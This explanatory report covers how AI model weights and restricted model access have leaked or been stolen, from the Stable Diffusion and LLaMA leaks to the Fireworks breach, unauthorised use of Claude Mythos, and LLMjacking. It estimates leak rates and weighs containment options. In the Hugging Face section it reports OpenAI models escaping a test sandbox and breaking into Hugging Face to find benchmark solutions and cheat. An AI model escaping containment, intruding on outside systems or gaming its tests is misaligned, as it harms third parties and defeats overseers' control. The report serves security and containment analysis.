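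In 2026, headlines about a "leaked model" at Anthropic referred to leaked documents. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning* explains that the company's content management system made uploaded files public by default, exposing nearly 3,000 internal documents. Some described an unreleased model that Anthropic considered its most powerful, so readers learned that the model existed but could not run it.

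### Had outsiders already received the file?

| Model | Date | Who held the copy | Route out | Among the strongest of its day? | When was an equal or better model openly available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | Probably one of about 1,000 approved researchers | Reportedly 4chan | Close to it, among image models | About 5 days later, when Stability released it |
| NovelAI's image model | October 2022 | The developer | Break-in, then file-sharing | Only for anime-style pictures | Unclear, but the model it was based on was already open |
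| LLaMA | March 2023 | Probably an approved applicant | Torrent link on 4chan | Close to it, until GPT-4 came out less than two weeks later | About 3 months later (Falcon) |
| Miqu | January 2024 | An employee of an early customer | Hugging Face, then 4chan | A step below | Less than 3 months later (Llama 3 70B) |

In three of the four cases, all but NovelAI, the developer had already given the file to outsiders. Only Stable Diffusion is known to have leaked shortly before a planned release. Meta had announced no plan to publish LLaMA, and The Decoder could not say whether Mistral intended to release Miqu officially. Including the unconfirmed cases would make leaks before a planned release look much more common, which is a good reason to be careful about counting them.

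It makes sense that recipients are the usual source, because an outsider with a legitimate copy does not have to get past the developer's security, and the developer cannot see what happens on the outsider's computer. But all four models were also popular with hobbyists and small enough to run at home. Stable Diffusion ran on ordinary consumer hardware, and a 70-billion-parameter model like Miqu takes up about 35 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Perhaps the models leaked because they were small and popular, and outsiders' access mattered less than it seems. These four cases fit both explanations. A confirmed early leak of Llama 3.1 405B would have helped distinguish them, because few hobbyists could have run a model that takes up 810 GB at 16 bits per parameter.

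The table also includes only models that someone shared publicly, so it provides almost no evidence about how often spies or competitors steal weights in secret.

None of the four was a leading developer's best closed model. A developer that gives its weights to no outside researchers or customers avoids the route by which most of these leaks happened, but still faces threats from intruders, its own staff and the data-centre companies that run its models. The NovelAI breach is weak evidence of how well a leading developer would cope with those threats, because NovelAI's developer, Anlatan, was a small company whose image generator was three days old.

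For the leaks whose replacement can be dated, the public gained access between five days and about three months early. Those periods were short because the same developer or another one was about to publish something as good. A leaked model well ahead of every open-weight rival would give its new users a longer advantage, possibly most of a year if the gap that Bengio and colleagues estimated still holds.

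## What have intruders and insiders taken from AI firms?

Intruders and disloyal employees have mostly taken documents, passwords and source code from AI firms. But in October 2026, Fireworks AI acknowledged that intruders had reached model files. Fireworks is an inference provider with more than 10,000 customers. It runs models for other businesses on its own servers and also fine-tunes models for them. A developer that refuses to give copies of its weights to researchers or early customers may still depend on such a company, because the weights have to be on somebody's machines.

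### Which Fireworks breach exposed model files?

Fireworks suffered two intrusions in October. On 6 October it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a security engineer's comparison of the company's bulletins, recounts that Fireworks first reported only that the intruder had reached keys and tokens some customers had stored with it for evaluation jobs. Fireworks said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic.

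The second intrusion came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The provider had a security incident on 23 October, and a day later someone used the provider to get into Fireworks' development machines. Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews.

On 9 November Fireworks published a longer account, which described a more serious breach. Investigators from the security firm Palo Alto Networks had found that the first intruder also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal, attributes this access to the first intruder. David's summary of the bulletin agrees, since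 it lists the model files before it turns to the second event. Two other accounts are less clear about which intrusion exposed what. 杨 lists all the exposed data together, and Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, mentions datasets and "other AI-related data" immediately after the second intrusion.

The best reading of the bulletin is therefore that the early October incident exposed model files. The later incident may have exposed more model files. Fireworks said only that it "led to additional customer data impact", and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it involved tens of thousands of files.

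Fireworks linked the first intrusion to a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models, but did not say who was behind the second. The group went after keys because a stolen key lets a buyer run a model on the victim's account immediately, with no hardware. Greig cites Google investigators who had seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. The buyers use a model without permission, as people did with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026, but they never hold its weights. The group probably came across the half-finished customer models while looking for keys.

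Fireworks has not explained how its credentials were compromised, so nobody outside the company knows how long the first intruder went unnoticed. On 7 October, a day after Fireworks noticed the misuse, someone used the credentials to read drivers' licence data that the ride-hailing company Uber kept in a cloud environment built for Fireworks. Uber's alerts did not go off, and Uber cut the connection on 9 October, when Fireworks told it about the problem.

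### What is an incomplete customer model worth?

"Incomplete" could mean that the model was not fully trained or that some of its files were missing. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, and a copy from halfway through will run, but less well than the finished model. 杨 understood the bulletin this way and wrote of unfinished weights. But a large model is also usually split across many files, and an intruder who got only some of them would have a model with missing layers, which will not run without repair. Fireworks has not said which it meant. It also wrote that the breach "impacted" the models, so it is unclear whether the intruder copied them or only had the chance to. If the intruder copied them, this was weight theft by the definitions used here.

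The NovelAI theft and the Miqu leak were minor compared with the loss of a leading model. Both models were built on open models that anyone could download, so the thief and the leaker gained only the additional training. In a July funding announcement, Fireworks (2026) described its customers as companies that increasingly build specialised AI on open models. Someone who stole one of these specialised models would also gain only the customer's additional training.

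That additional training can be a very small part of the whole. Fine-tuning services often leave the original weights alone and train an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that the program adds to them. In the most common method, each large table of *d* × *d* weights gets two thin tables, one of *d* × *r* and one of *r* × *d*, whose product is the change to the large table. The share of new numbers is then

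2*dr* ÷ *d*² = 2*r* ÷ *d*

At typical values of *d* = 8,192 and *r* = 16, the adapter has about 0.4% as many numbers as the table it modifies. It is useless on its own but works fully when combined with the public model. Fireworks has not said whether the exposed files were adapters or whole models.

The customers may still have lost something valuable. A company may have spent months collecting training examples, and a fine-tuned model sometimes reproduces private text from them. But the breach gave the thief little general capability that the public did not already have, unless a customer had trained a model from scratch or for a dangerous purpose, and no such case has been reported.

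### How did the damage reach Fireworks' customers?

Cursor, which makes a program for writing code with AI, suffered more than any other customer that has spoken publicly. Its report of 13 November traced the trouble to a key it had given to Fireworks, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026). Lazzaroni (2026), in *Cursor victime d’une cyberattaque*, sets out what followed:

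- The key opened a store of past sessions with Cursor's coding agents, mostly from 2025. It only allowed reading, so the intruder could not change the files but could copy them.
- Cursor had failed to remove some passwords and keys from these records. The intruder used them to enter several online tools that Cursor's staff relied on.
- Those tools gave access to archived source code, emails with customer support and more credentials, including some that users had sent to the support team.
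- On 29 October one of the credentials let the intruder put a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, an add-on for programmers, on the servers that supply Cursor's users.

The malicious copy stayed up for about 11 hours and tried to gain access to the computers of those who installed it. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, reports that up to 5,000 developers were exposed. Cursor has not said how many computers the attack compromised. The intruder did not enter Anthropic's own systems.

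Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to run open-weight models. Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, reports that the attackers accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Fireworks first contacted Notion on 2 November, almost four weeks after discovering the first breach. Notion didn't learn until 6 November that the attackers might have accessed customer data.

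The Uber, Cursor and Notion cases all point to Fireworks, but David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion was behind all three. Different people could have bought or found different keys.

### What did outsiders get from OpenAI and Microsoft?

Metz (2024), in The New York Times's *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*, reported that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and took design details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds and stores its models.

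OpenAI told its staff about the intrusion at a meeting in April 2023 and informed its board. It did not tell the public or the police, because its executives believed that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners and was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the intrusion in July 2024 because people who knew about it talked to a reporter. It is unknown how long the hacker had access.

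After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him over a separate disclosure of information and disagreed with his description of its security. His concern was reasonable even if the hacker was a private individual, because an intelligence service could probably have read the forum too. The loss mattered even though no weights were taken, because a staff forum records know-how that engineers would otherwise pass on in conversation.

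A company could probably keep a similar case quiet today, since the clause on unauthorised access in California's SB 53 covers only weights.

In January 2024 Microsoft announced that a group it calls Midnight Blizzard had been reading the email of some of the company's senior leaders and security and legal staff. The US and British governments identify the group as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group gained access in late November 2023 by trying common passwords until one opened an old test account. Microsoft noticed on 12 January, about seven weeks later, and told the public within another week.

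The breach is relevant to model weights because Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and held copies of its models. Microsoft initially said it had no evidence that the group had accessed customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems. In March it reported that the group had used secrets found in the emails to get into some source-code repositories and internal systems. It did not report that the group had accessed any AI system.

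This is only slightly reassuring about the weights. According to Microsoft, the group first searched the mailboxes for information about itself. Nothing public suggests that it tried to copy a model, so the defences around the models may never have been tested. The breach does show that a state agency could get weeks of access to the corporate email of one of the few companies that held OpenAI's weights.

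Microsoft had failed to notice another state intrusion a few months earlier. In May 2023 a group linked to China began reading mailboxes that Microsoft hosted for US officials and others, using a stolen Microsoft signing key to create digital proof that a user had logged in. The US State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed the intrusion about a month later. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in 2024 that the intrusion had been preventable. Microsoft could not establish how the group had obtained the key.

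### What did OpenAI's models reach at Hugging Face?

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced an intrusion that had lasted over a weekend. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that its services used. An autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack, in thousands of actions. Hugging Face did not yet know which model the system used.

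OpenAI then attributed the intrusion to its own models. It had been testing their ability to attack computer systems, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to ExploitGym, the test they were taking, and broke in to find information that would help them cheat. OpenAI's security team noticed the activity, but Hugging Face had already detected and begun containing it when the two companies made contact.

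The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased experimental model, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). By the end of July, OpenAI had found that the models affected more outside organisations than it had first reported. These organisations included customers of other AI infrastructure companies.

There is no report that the models reached any weights. Most of what Hugging Face hosts is free to download, so copying it would have been no loss. The company was concerned that the intruder might have altered public models, but it found no sign of that. Companies also store private models on the site. Hugging Face did not list any of these as exposed, though it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customer data.

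The episode does not fit neatly among leaks, thefts and unauthorised access. A closed model can attack outside systems by sending commands over the internet while its weights stay on the developer's servers.

For its investigation, Hugging Face wanted a model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but the commercial services it tried first blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. It instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. The company said this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, but it advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready.

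### What did Linwei Ding take from Google?

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, took designs for the systems that train AI models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's specialised AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. The department did not mention model weights.

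While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told potential investors he could adapt Google's designs to build an AI supercomputer. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

Google was very slow to notice what Ding had taken. According to the original indictment of March 2024, he had pasted material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them. Google questioned him in December 2023 about some more recent uploads, and he assured an investigator that he had deleted the files. Google searched his earlier network activity only at the end of that month, after learning that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own company. By then about 19 months had passed since the first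 upload. The public learned of the case from the indictment.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding had such intent or knowledge, but upheld the trade-secret counts, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

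On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Each remaining count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding must also pay about $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine. *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives the fine as $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese companies linked to him, and Beijing objected (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

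If a disorganised thief could go unnoticed for 19 months at a company with Google's resources, a careful one might never have been detected. That holds for documents but doesn't apply directly to weights, which are much larger. Two thousand pages of plain text, at about 3,000 characters a page, come to 6 megabytes. A trillion-parameter model of about a terabyte is roughly 170,000 times as large. Diagrams would make the documents larger, but sending them would still look like ordinary office traffic. A terabyte going to a personal account should stand out, provided that someone is measuring how much data leaves the network.

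The designs could be worth more than a model in the long run. The weights of a Google model from 2022 would be obsolete by now, but a company that knew how to build Google's supercomputers could build its own and train many later models on them, if it also had the factories, chips and engineers.

### What does xAI say its former engineer took?

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025. In its complaint it alleged that Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal storage system on 25 July, three days before he resigned. He had accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI shares. The company said that it found the copying on 11 August, when it reviewed its security logs, and that Li admitted in a meeting to taking files and trying to hide the fact. Early in September a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative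 AI at OpenAI.

The dispute concerned confidential technical material, including source code, behind xAI's chatbot Grok. xAI did not publicly claim that Li had taken Grok's weights. xAI later sued OpenAI too, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a judge dismissed an early version of that suit because xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI itself had done anything wrong.

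These are one side's allegations in a dispute between commercial rivals, so they are weaker evidence than the trial record in Ding's case. If xAI's dates are right, it found the copying in about two and a half weeks, far faster than Google did. That was still too slow to keep the files contained, since an engineer who has them at home for two weeks has time to make more copies.

### Why do suppliers appear so often, and weights so rarely?

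| Case | Who got in | What they reached | Weights? | Time before discovery | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | An employee | Over 2,000 pages on chips and data-centre software | None reported | About 19 months | Indictment |
| OpenAI, 2023 | An outsider, probably a private individual | Staff discussions of designs | No | Unknown | Newspaper report more than a year later |
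| Microsoft, 2023–24 | A Russian state group | Executives' email, then some source code | None reported | About 7 weeks | Company notice |
| xAI, 2025 | An engineer, allegedly | Confidential files and source code | None claimed | About 2½ weeks | Lawsuit |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's models | Internal datasets and credentials | None reported | Days | Company notice |
| Fireworks, found 6 October 2026 | A criminal group | Keys, billing data, datasets, model files | Incomplete customer models | Unknown | Company bulletins |
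| Fireworks, 24 October 2026 | Unknown | Development machines and customer data | Unclear | Same day | Company bulletin |

Intruders have repeatedly reached AI companies through suppliers, because the companies give suppliers keys. Fireworks' cloud provider exposed Fireworks, which in turn exposed at least three of its customers. Braintrust, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, also stored its customers' keys to AI models. According to SecurityWeek, Braintrust said after a breach in 2026 that at least one customer was affected and that three others had reported suspicious jumps in their use of AI services. A security executive quoted by SecurityWeek thought Notion probably had keys stored at Braintrust. If so, two suppliers exposed Notion's secrets in the same year.

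In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed a breach at Mixpanel, a company that analysed how people used OpenAI's website. The intruder got names, email addresses and similar details of some of OpenAI's business users. OpenAI said the breach did not affect passwords or access tokens, and it stopped using Mixpanel.

A breach at an analytics company cannot expose weights the company never had. The suppliers that matter most to a developer of closed models are those that run the models or can access the servers running them. Fireworks was such a supplier for its customers, and Microsoft was one for OpenAI.

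Weights rarely appear among the losses, perhaps partly because the files are large and few people need access to them. They are also less useful to criminals, who can sell a stolen key at once but need expensive hardware to make money from a large model. These obstacles matter less to a government, which can afford the hardware and can wait. The table also leaves out thefts that went unnoticed or undisclosed.

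The first public account of an intrusion has also tended to understate it. Fireworks first said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, then reversed itself a month later. Microsoft at first had no evidence that the Russian group had reached source code, but found evidence seven weeks later. OpenAI added to its list of affected organisations within weeks. Hugging Face published its assurances the same week it detected the intrusion, before it had finished investigating. When a company says a few days after a break-in that its models are safe, the statement usually covers only what it has checked so far.

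## Can access restrictions fail while the weights stay secure?

Access restrictions can fail while the weights stay secure. In April 2026, a small online group used Claude Mythos Preview without permission for at least two weeks. Anthropic had considered the model too dangerous for general release. There is no report that the group obtained its weights. On a larger scale, criminals steal customers' keys to models on general sale and resell the access.

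### Who was supposed to have Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April and withheld it from the public because of its skill at attacking software. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser during testing. It also wrote working exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. One combined four flaws to escape a browser's protective layers, work that would typically take an expert months.

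Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to the model to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations. This was a modest form of containment, meant to give them time to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable model.

In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, thought thousands of people at the fifty or so partner organisations probably had access, and said unauthorised use "was bound to happen". As with LLaMA's applicants, the risk grows with the number of people who have access. But the group reportedly got in through a contractor that evaluated models for Anthropic, and a count of the partners' employees could easily miss people with that kind of access.

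### What did the group do?

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) was the first to report that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed source, but it also saw documents, screenshots and a live demonstration, so the access itself is well supported.

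Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes more of the report. The forum was a Discord channel whose members search for information about unreleased models. One member had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use some of them. The group combined that access with an informed guess about where to find the new model. If this is right, the contractor's permission to use some models was enough to reach one that it didn't cover, and a separate check for each model would probably have kept the group out.

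The person told Bloomberg that the group had not asked Mythos about cybersecurity and had instead given it tasks such as building simple websites, hoping Anthropic wouldn't notice. This part of the story is weaker, because people who admit to unauthorised use have an obvious reason to describe it as harmless. The person also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic first said that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through an outside vendor's environment, and that it had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond that environment or affected its own systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, puts the number of users at three and reports that by 28 April Anthropic had revoked the access and had no other concerns about access control. The group therefore had the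 model for between two and three weeks. The lack of other concerns is hard to reconcile with the claim about other unreleased models, unless Anthropic had closed that route as well.

The wording of the first statement suggests that Anthropic learned of the group from Bloomberg. If so, its monitoring had missed two weeks of regular use, and a group that did not talk to reporters might have kept its access longer.

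It is unclear whether anyone else got in. In June, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the US government suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. The report rests on one unnamed person and does not identify the group or its method. Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter in their discussions of the export limits. Lindner had concluded in April that if a Discord group could get in, China already had, which is a reasonable guess about China's capabilities but not evidence that it gained access.

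### How was this different from the March exposure?

Mythos had already been in the news on 26 March, because Anthropic had accidentally made internal documents public. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) described one of them, a draft blog post that named the model and called it "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic blamed "human error" and closed public access to the files after Fortune, Nolan's magazine, alerted it.

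Readers of the draft also learned that Anthropic planned to start with a small group of customers, but they got neither the weights nor access to the model. Fortune's headline in April referred to users who "leaked" Mythos, so it is easy to count two leaks of the model, even though no one has reported that its weights got out.

### How large is the trade in hijacked access?

Criminals also break into the accounts of companies that pay to use AI models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026) describes this trade. "LLMjacking" means running a large language model on someone else's account, usually with a stolen key or login token. Mandiant, Google's security business, had dealt with several cases that year, at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport.

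*LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges could pass $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million in total at some organisations before they revoked the access. *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the trade, describes half a million requests in eight hours, or about 17 a second. The sellers offered "unlimited" AI for $60.

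Some groups now specialise in breaking into accounts and others in selling the access. The sellers run gateways that pool stolen accounts and route customers' requests through them. The group behind the first Fireworks breach was in this business. The trade is at least two years old. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) already estimated that a victim could lose more than $100,000 a day.

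Most of this is fraud and has little to do with containment, because anyone can buy access to the same models legally. It becomes a failure of containment when the buyer is someone the developer refuses to serve. Sysdig found that sellers supplied organisations in sanctioned countries and people whom AI services had banned.

Anthropic prohibits use of its models from within China, but resellers there offer Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* describes an investigation by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found that resellers keep prices low partly by using stolen credentials. Some secretly substitute another model for Claude. Resellers also sell users' prompts and answers as training data, which rival developers can use for distillation.

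### What can a developer still control?

A developer whose model someone is misusing on its own servers has several options that it loses once someone has the file.

| | Unauthorised use of a hosted model | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the use | Close the account or switch the model off | Impossible without finding every copy |
| Finding out what happened | Check the records of requests | No records reach the developer |
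| Limiting the amount | Cap requests or spending | Only the thief's hardware sets a limit |
| Safeguards | Filters and trained refusals still apply | The thief has no filters and can train the refusals away |

A developer can withdraw a hosted model from every customer, as Anthropic did in June. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards that the company had just released to the public. Anthropic then shut off both models for all customers, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). In a 30 June post quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day.

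The withdrawal could also be selective. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that Cisco and the security company Dragos kept the earlier preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access. Meta could not selectively withdraw access to LLaMA because people already had the file.

Closing accounts is less effective than switching off a model. Red Canary's *Cloud service hijacking* explains that resellers spread their customers' requests over several accounts so they can continue when one closes. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that users in China have kept finding ways around Anthropic's location checks. A developer can stop any misuse it knows about, but it may not be able to keep out a large group of people willing to pay for new accounts.

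Records of requests help a developer find misuse it did not prevent. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* summarises a threat report that Anthropic published in September 2026. One user, posing as an American defence supplier, had used Claude to prepare a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system. Anthropic linked the user to a Chinese defence manufacturer. Another user had used Claude to write roughly 16 pieces of software for electronic warfare and for attacking air defences, with a default scenario that included targets in Taiwan. If these users had been running stolen weights, Anthropic would have had no requests to examine. But the users already had the work by the time Anthropic published its findings.

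Some business customers require the developer not to keep their data. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced a system in September that combines this arrangement with automated monitoring for misuse. Attackers who run a model themselves can avoid such monitoring. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) describes suspected China-linked hackers who ran AI models inside cloud systems they had broken into, which gave them computing power at the victims' expense and less outside scrutiny.

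Limits on volume help only if they are low enough. If tokens cost $10 per million, for example, a hijacked account that runs up $1 million in charges has produced or processed 100 billion tokens. A spending cap of $1,000 a day would have limited the thief to 100 million tokens a day, which is still more than enough to get one dangerous answer.

The remaining safeguards may be weakest on the models that developers restrict most tightly. Glasswing's partners needed Mythos Preview to find and test flaws, so filters that blocked this work would have made the model useless to them. An intruder who reaches a version meant for trusted users probably faces the same looser safeguards as those users. Anthropic did not specify in its statements about the incident which safeguards applied in the vendor's environment.

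Monitoring apparently failed to detect the Discord group, but it may still have restrained what the group did. If the group's account is true, its members built simple websites because they expected Anthropic to notice anything more suspicious. Someone running a stolen copy of the weights would not have had to worry about Anthropic noticing.

### When is brief use enough?

Users who lose access to a model keep the output it has already given them. The Next Web reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to find serious flaws overnight and had complete, working exploits by morning. The Discord group had access for at least 14 nights. If five people had each run one such search a night, they would have made at least 70 attempts, and even a low success rate would have left them with some exploits after Anthropic revoked their access.

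An attack can also be well under way before the developer notices. Nolan recounts that Anthropic discovered a Chinese state-sponsored group had been using Claude Code in a campaign to infiltrate about 30 organisations. Anthropic then spent ten days investigating the extent of the campaign, banning the group's accounts and notifying the organisations. It could stop the group from using Claude, but it could not retrieve anything the attackers had already taken.

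Losing access to the model matters to a user who wants working exploits, because an exploit stops working on any computer whose owner has patched the flaw. Glasswing's partners were using Mythos to find flaws at the same time. Mozilla, for example, used it to identify and patch 271 flaws in Firefox. Exploits collected during two weeks of access would therefore gradually lose their value, while someone with the weights could keep searching for new ones after each patch, for as long as the model could still find flaws that defenders had missed.

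Instructions for making a weapon would not expire in this way, because human biology can't be patched like software. A single successful conversation might do nearly as much damage as stolen weights, though it might do less because someone who had trouble following the instructions would need to go back to the model for help. For capabilities of this kind, a developer has to stop the first dangerous answer, since closing the account afterwards would help much less.

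## How often do model weights get out?

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues had found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. More than 100 experts contributed to their report, which makes this the most authoritative count available. Whether the count is correct depends on how theft is defined. Turning it into a rate would also require knowing how many models could have got out and how many thefts never became public.

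### Which definition makes the finding true?

The 2022 NovelAI break-in contradicts the finding, unless the finding covers only general-purpose AI (models that can perform a wide variety of tasks) or unless "confirmed" requires a published account of the copying itself. Someone compiling a list of weight thefts from summaries could easily miss this case. A 2023 copy of Wikipedia's article on NovelAI, at iiab.live, mentions leaked source code but not weights.

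The Fireworks breach happened in October 2026, so it can't contradict a finding about the period up to December 2025. It might contradict an updated version of that finding if the intruder copied the customers' incomplete models. Fireworks' investigation was still open in November, and 杨 noted that it might still find more damage.

The finding is therefore true if weight theft means the confirmed copying of a general-purpose model's complete weights by someone with no right to them. By that definition, there were still no publicly known cases in early December 2026. If probable cases at small companies count too, there was at least one, and at least two if the Fireworks intruder made copies.

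### Did anyone steal a leading closed model in 2026?

By early December 2026, nobody had confirmed a theft of a leading developer's closed weights, although two accusations that year sounded like weight theft. In July the US government accused Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, of covertly copying an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3. OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's database of AI incidents, treats this as an alleged theft of intellectual property. But the alleged method was distillation, which uses a model's answers and doesn't require its weights.

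In September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA similarly accused six China-based companies of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

Distillation on that scale is weak evidence that the six companies did not have the weights. With a copy of Claude, they could have generated as much training data as they liked on their own machines, without any risk that Anthropic would notice. The same reasoning doesn't apply to governments. An intelligence service that had stolen a model might well keep it from commercial developers, since every extra user would make exposure more likely.

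### How much does a clean record prove?

The weights of four models are known to have got out between 2022 and 2024: Stable Diffusion, NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu. We can't judge how often this happens without knowing how many models there were in total, because four losses would be alarming among eight models but close to nothing among thousands.

The right denominator also differs from case to case. NovelAI should be counted among all the small companies that keep a fine-tuned model private, of which there are probably thousands, given that Fireworks alone has more than 10,000 customers. Stable Diffusion, LLaMA and Miqu should be counted among other models whose developers gave the file to outsiders. None of the four belongs with the closed models of leading developers, which have had no public leaks.

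For those closed models, a reasonable unit is the developer-year, meaning one developer guarding its models for one year. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, so it has about 6.5 developer-years by December 2026. Anthropic and Google, counted from early 2023, have about 3.75 each. The total is about 14 developer-years with no known public leak. It is almost certain that none occurred, because thousands of people would have noticed if a model like GPT-4 had appeared on a file-sharing network.

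Statisticians have a shortcut for records like this, called the rule of three. If something has not happened in *n* trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. The reasoning is to ask how high the rate could be before a clean record became surprising. If leaks happen at random, at an average rate of *r* per developer-year, then

chance of no leak in *n* developer-years = e^(−*rn*)

This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. With 14 developer-years, the limit is

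3 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.21

or about 21% per developer-year. At that rate three developers would average 0.64 leaks a year between them, and the chance of at least one leak in any given year would be 1 − e^(−0.64), or about 47%. In other words, the clean record still allows almost even odds of a leak every year.

The 47% figure is an upper bound, not a forecast. If each developer had about a 5% chance of a leak per year, a record with no leaks would have had about an even chance, and the chance of a leak from at least one of the three developers would be about 14% a year. A rate of zero fits the record best, but it is implausible.

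The whole calculation is an illustration, and its assumptions are easy to doubt:

- It treats 2020 and 2026 as equally dangerous, although the models are now far more valuable and attackers have better tools, including AI.
- It treats the three companies as equally well protected, which nobody outside them can check.
- It assumes that leaks would happen independently, although a flaw in software that all three use could expose them together.
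- It leaves out other companies with closed models, such as xAI. Including them would lower the limit, but it would also mix developers whose security may be very different.

Three developers add only three developer-years of data each year, so the limit would not fall to 5% until about 2042, even if none of them had a leak before then.

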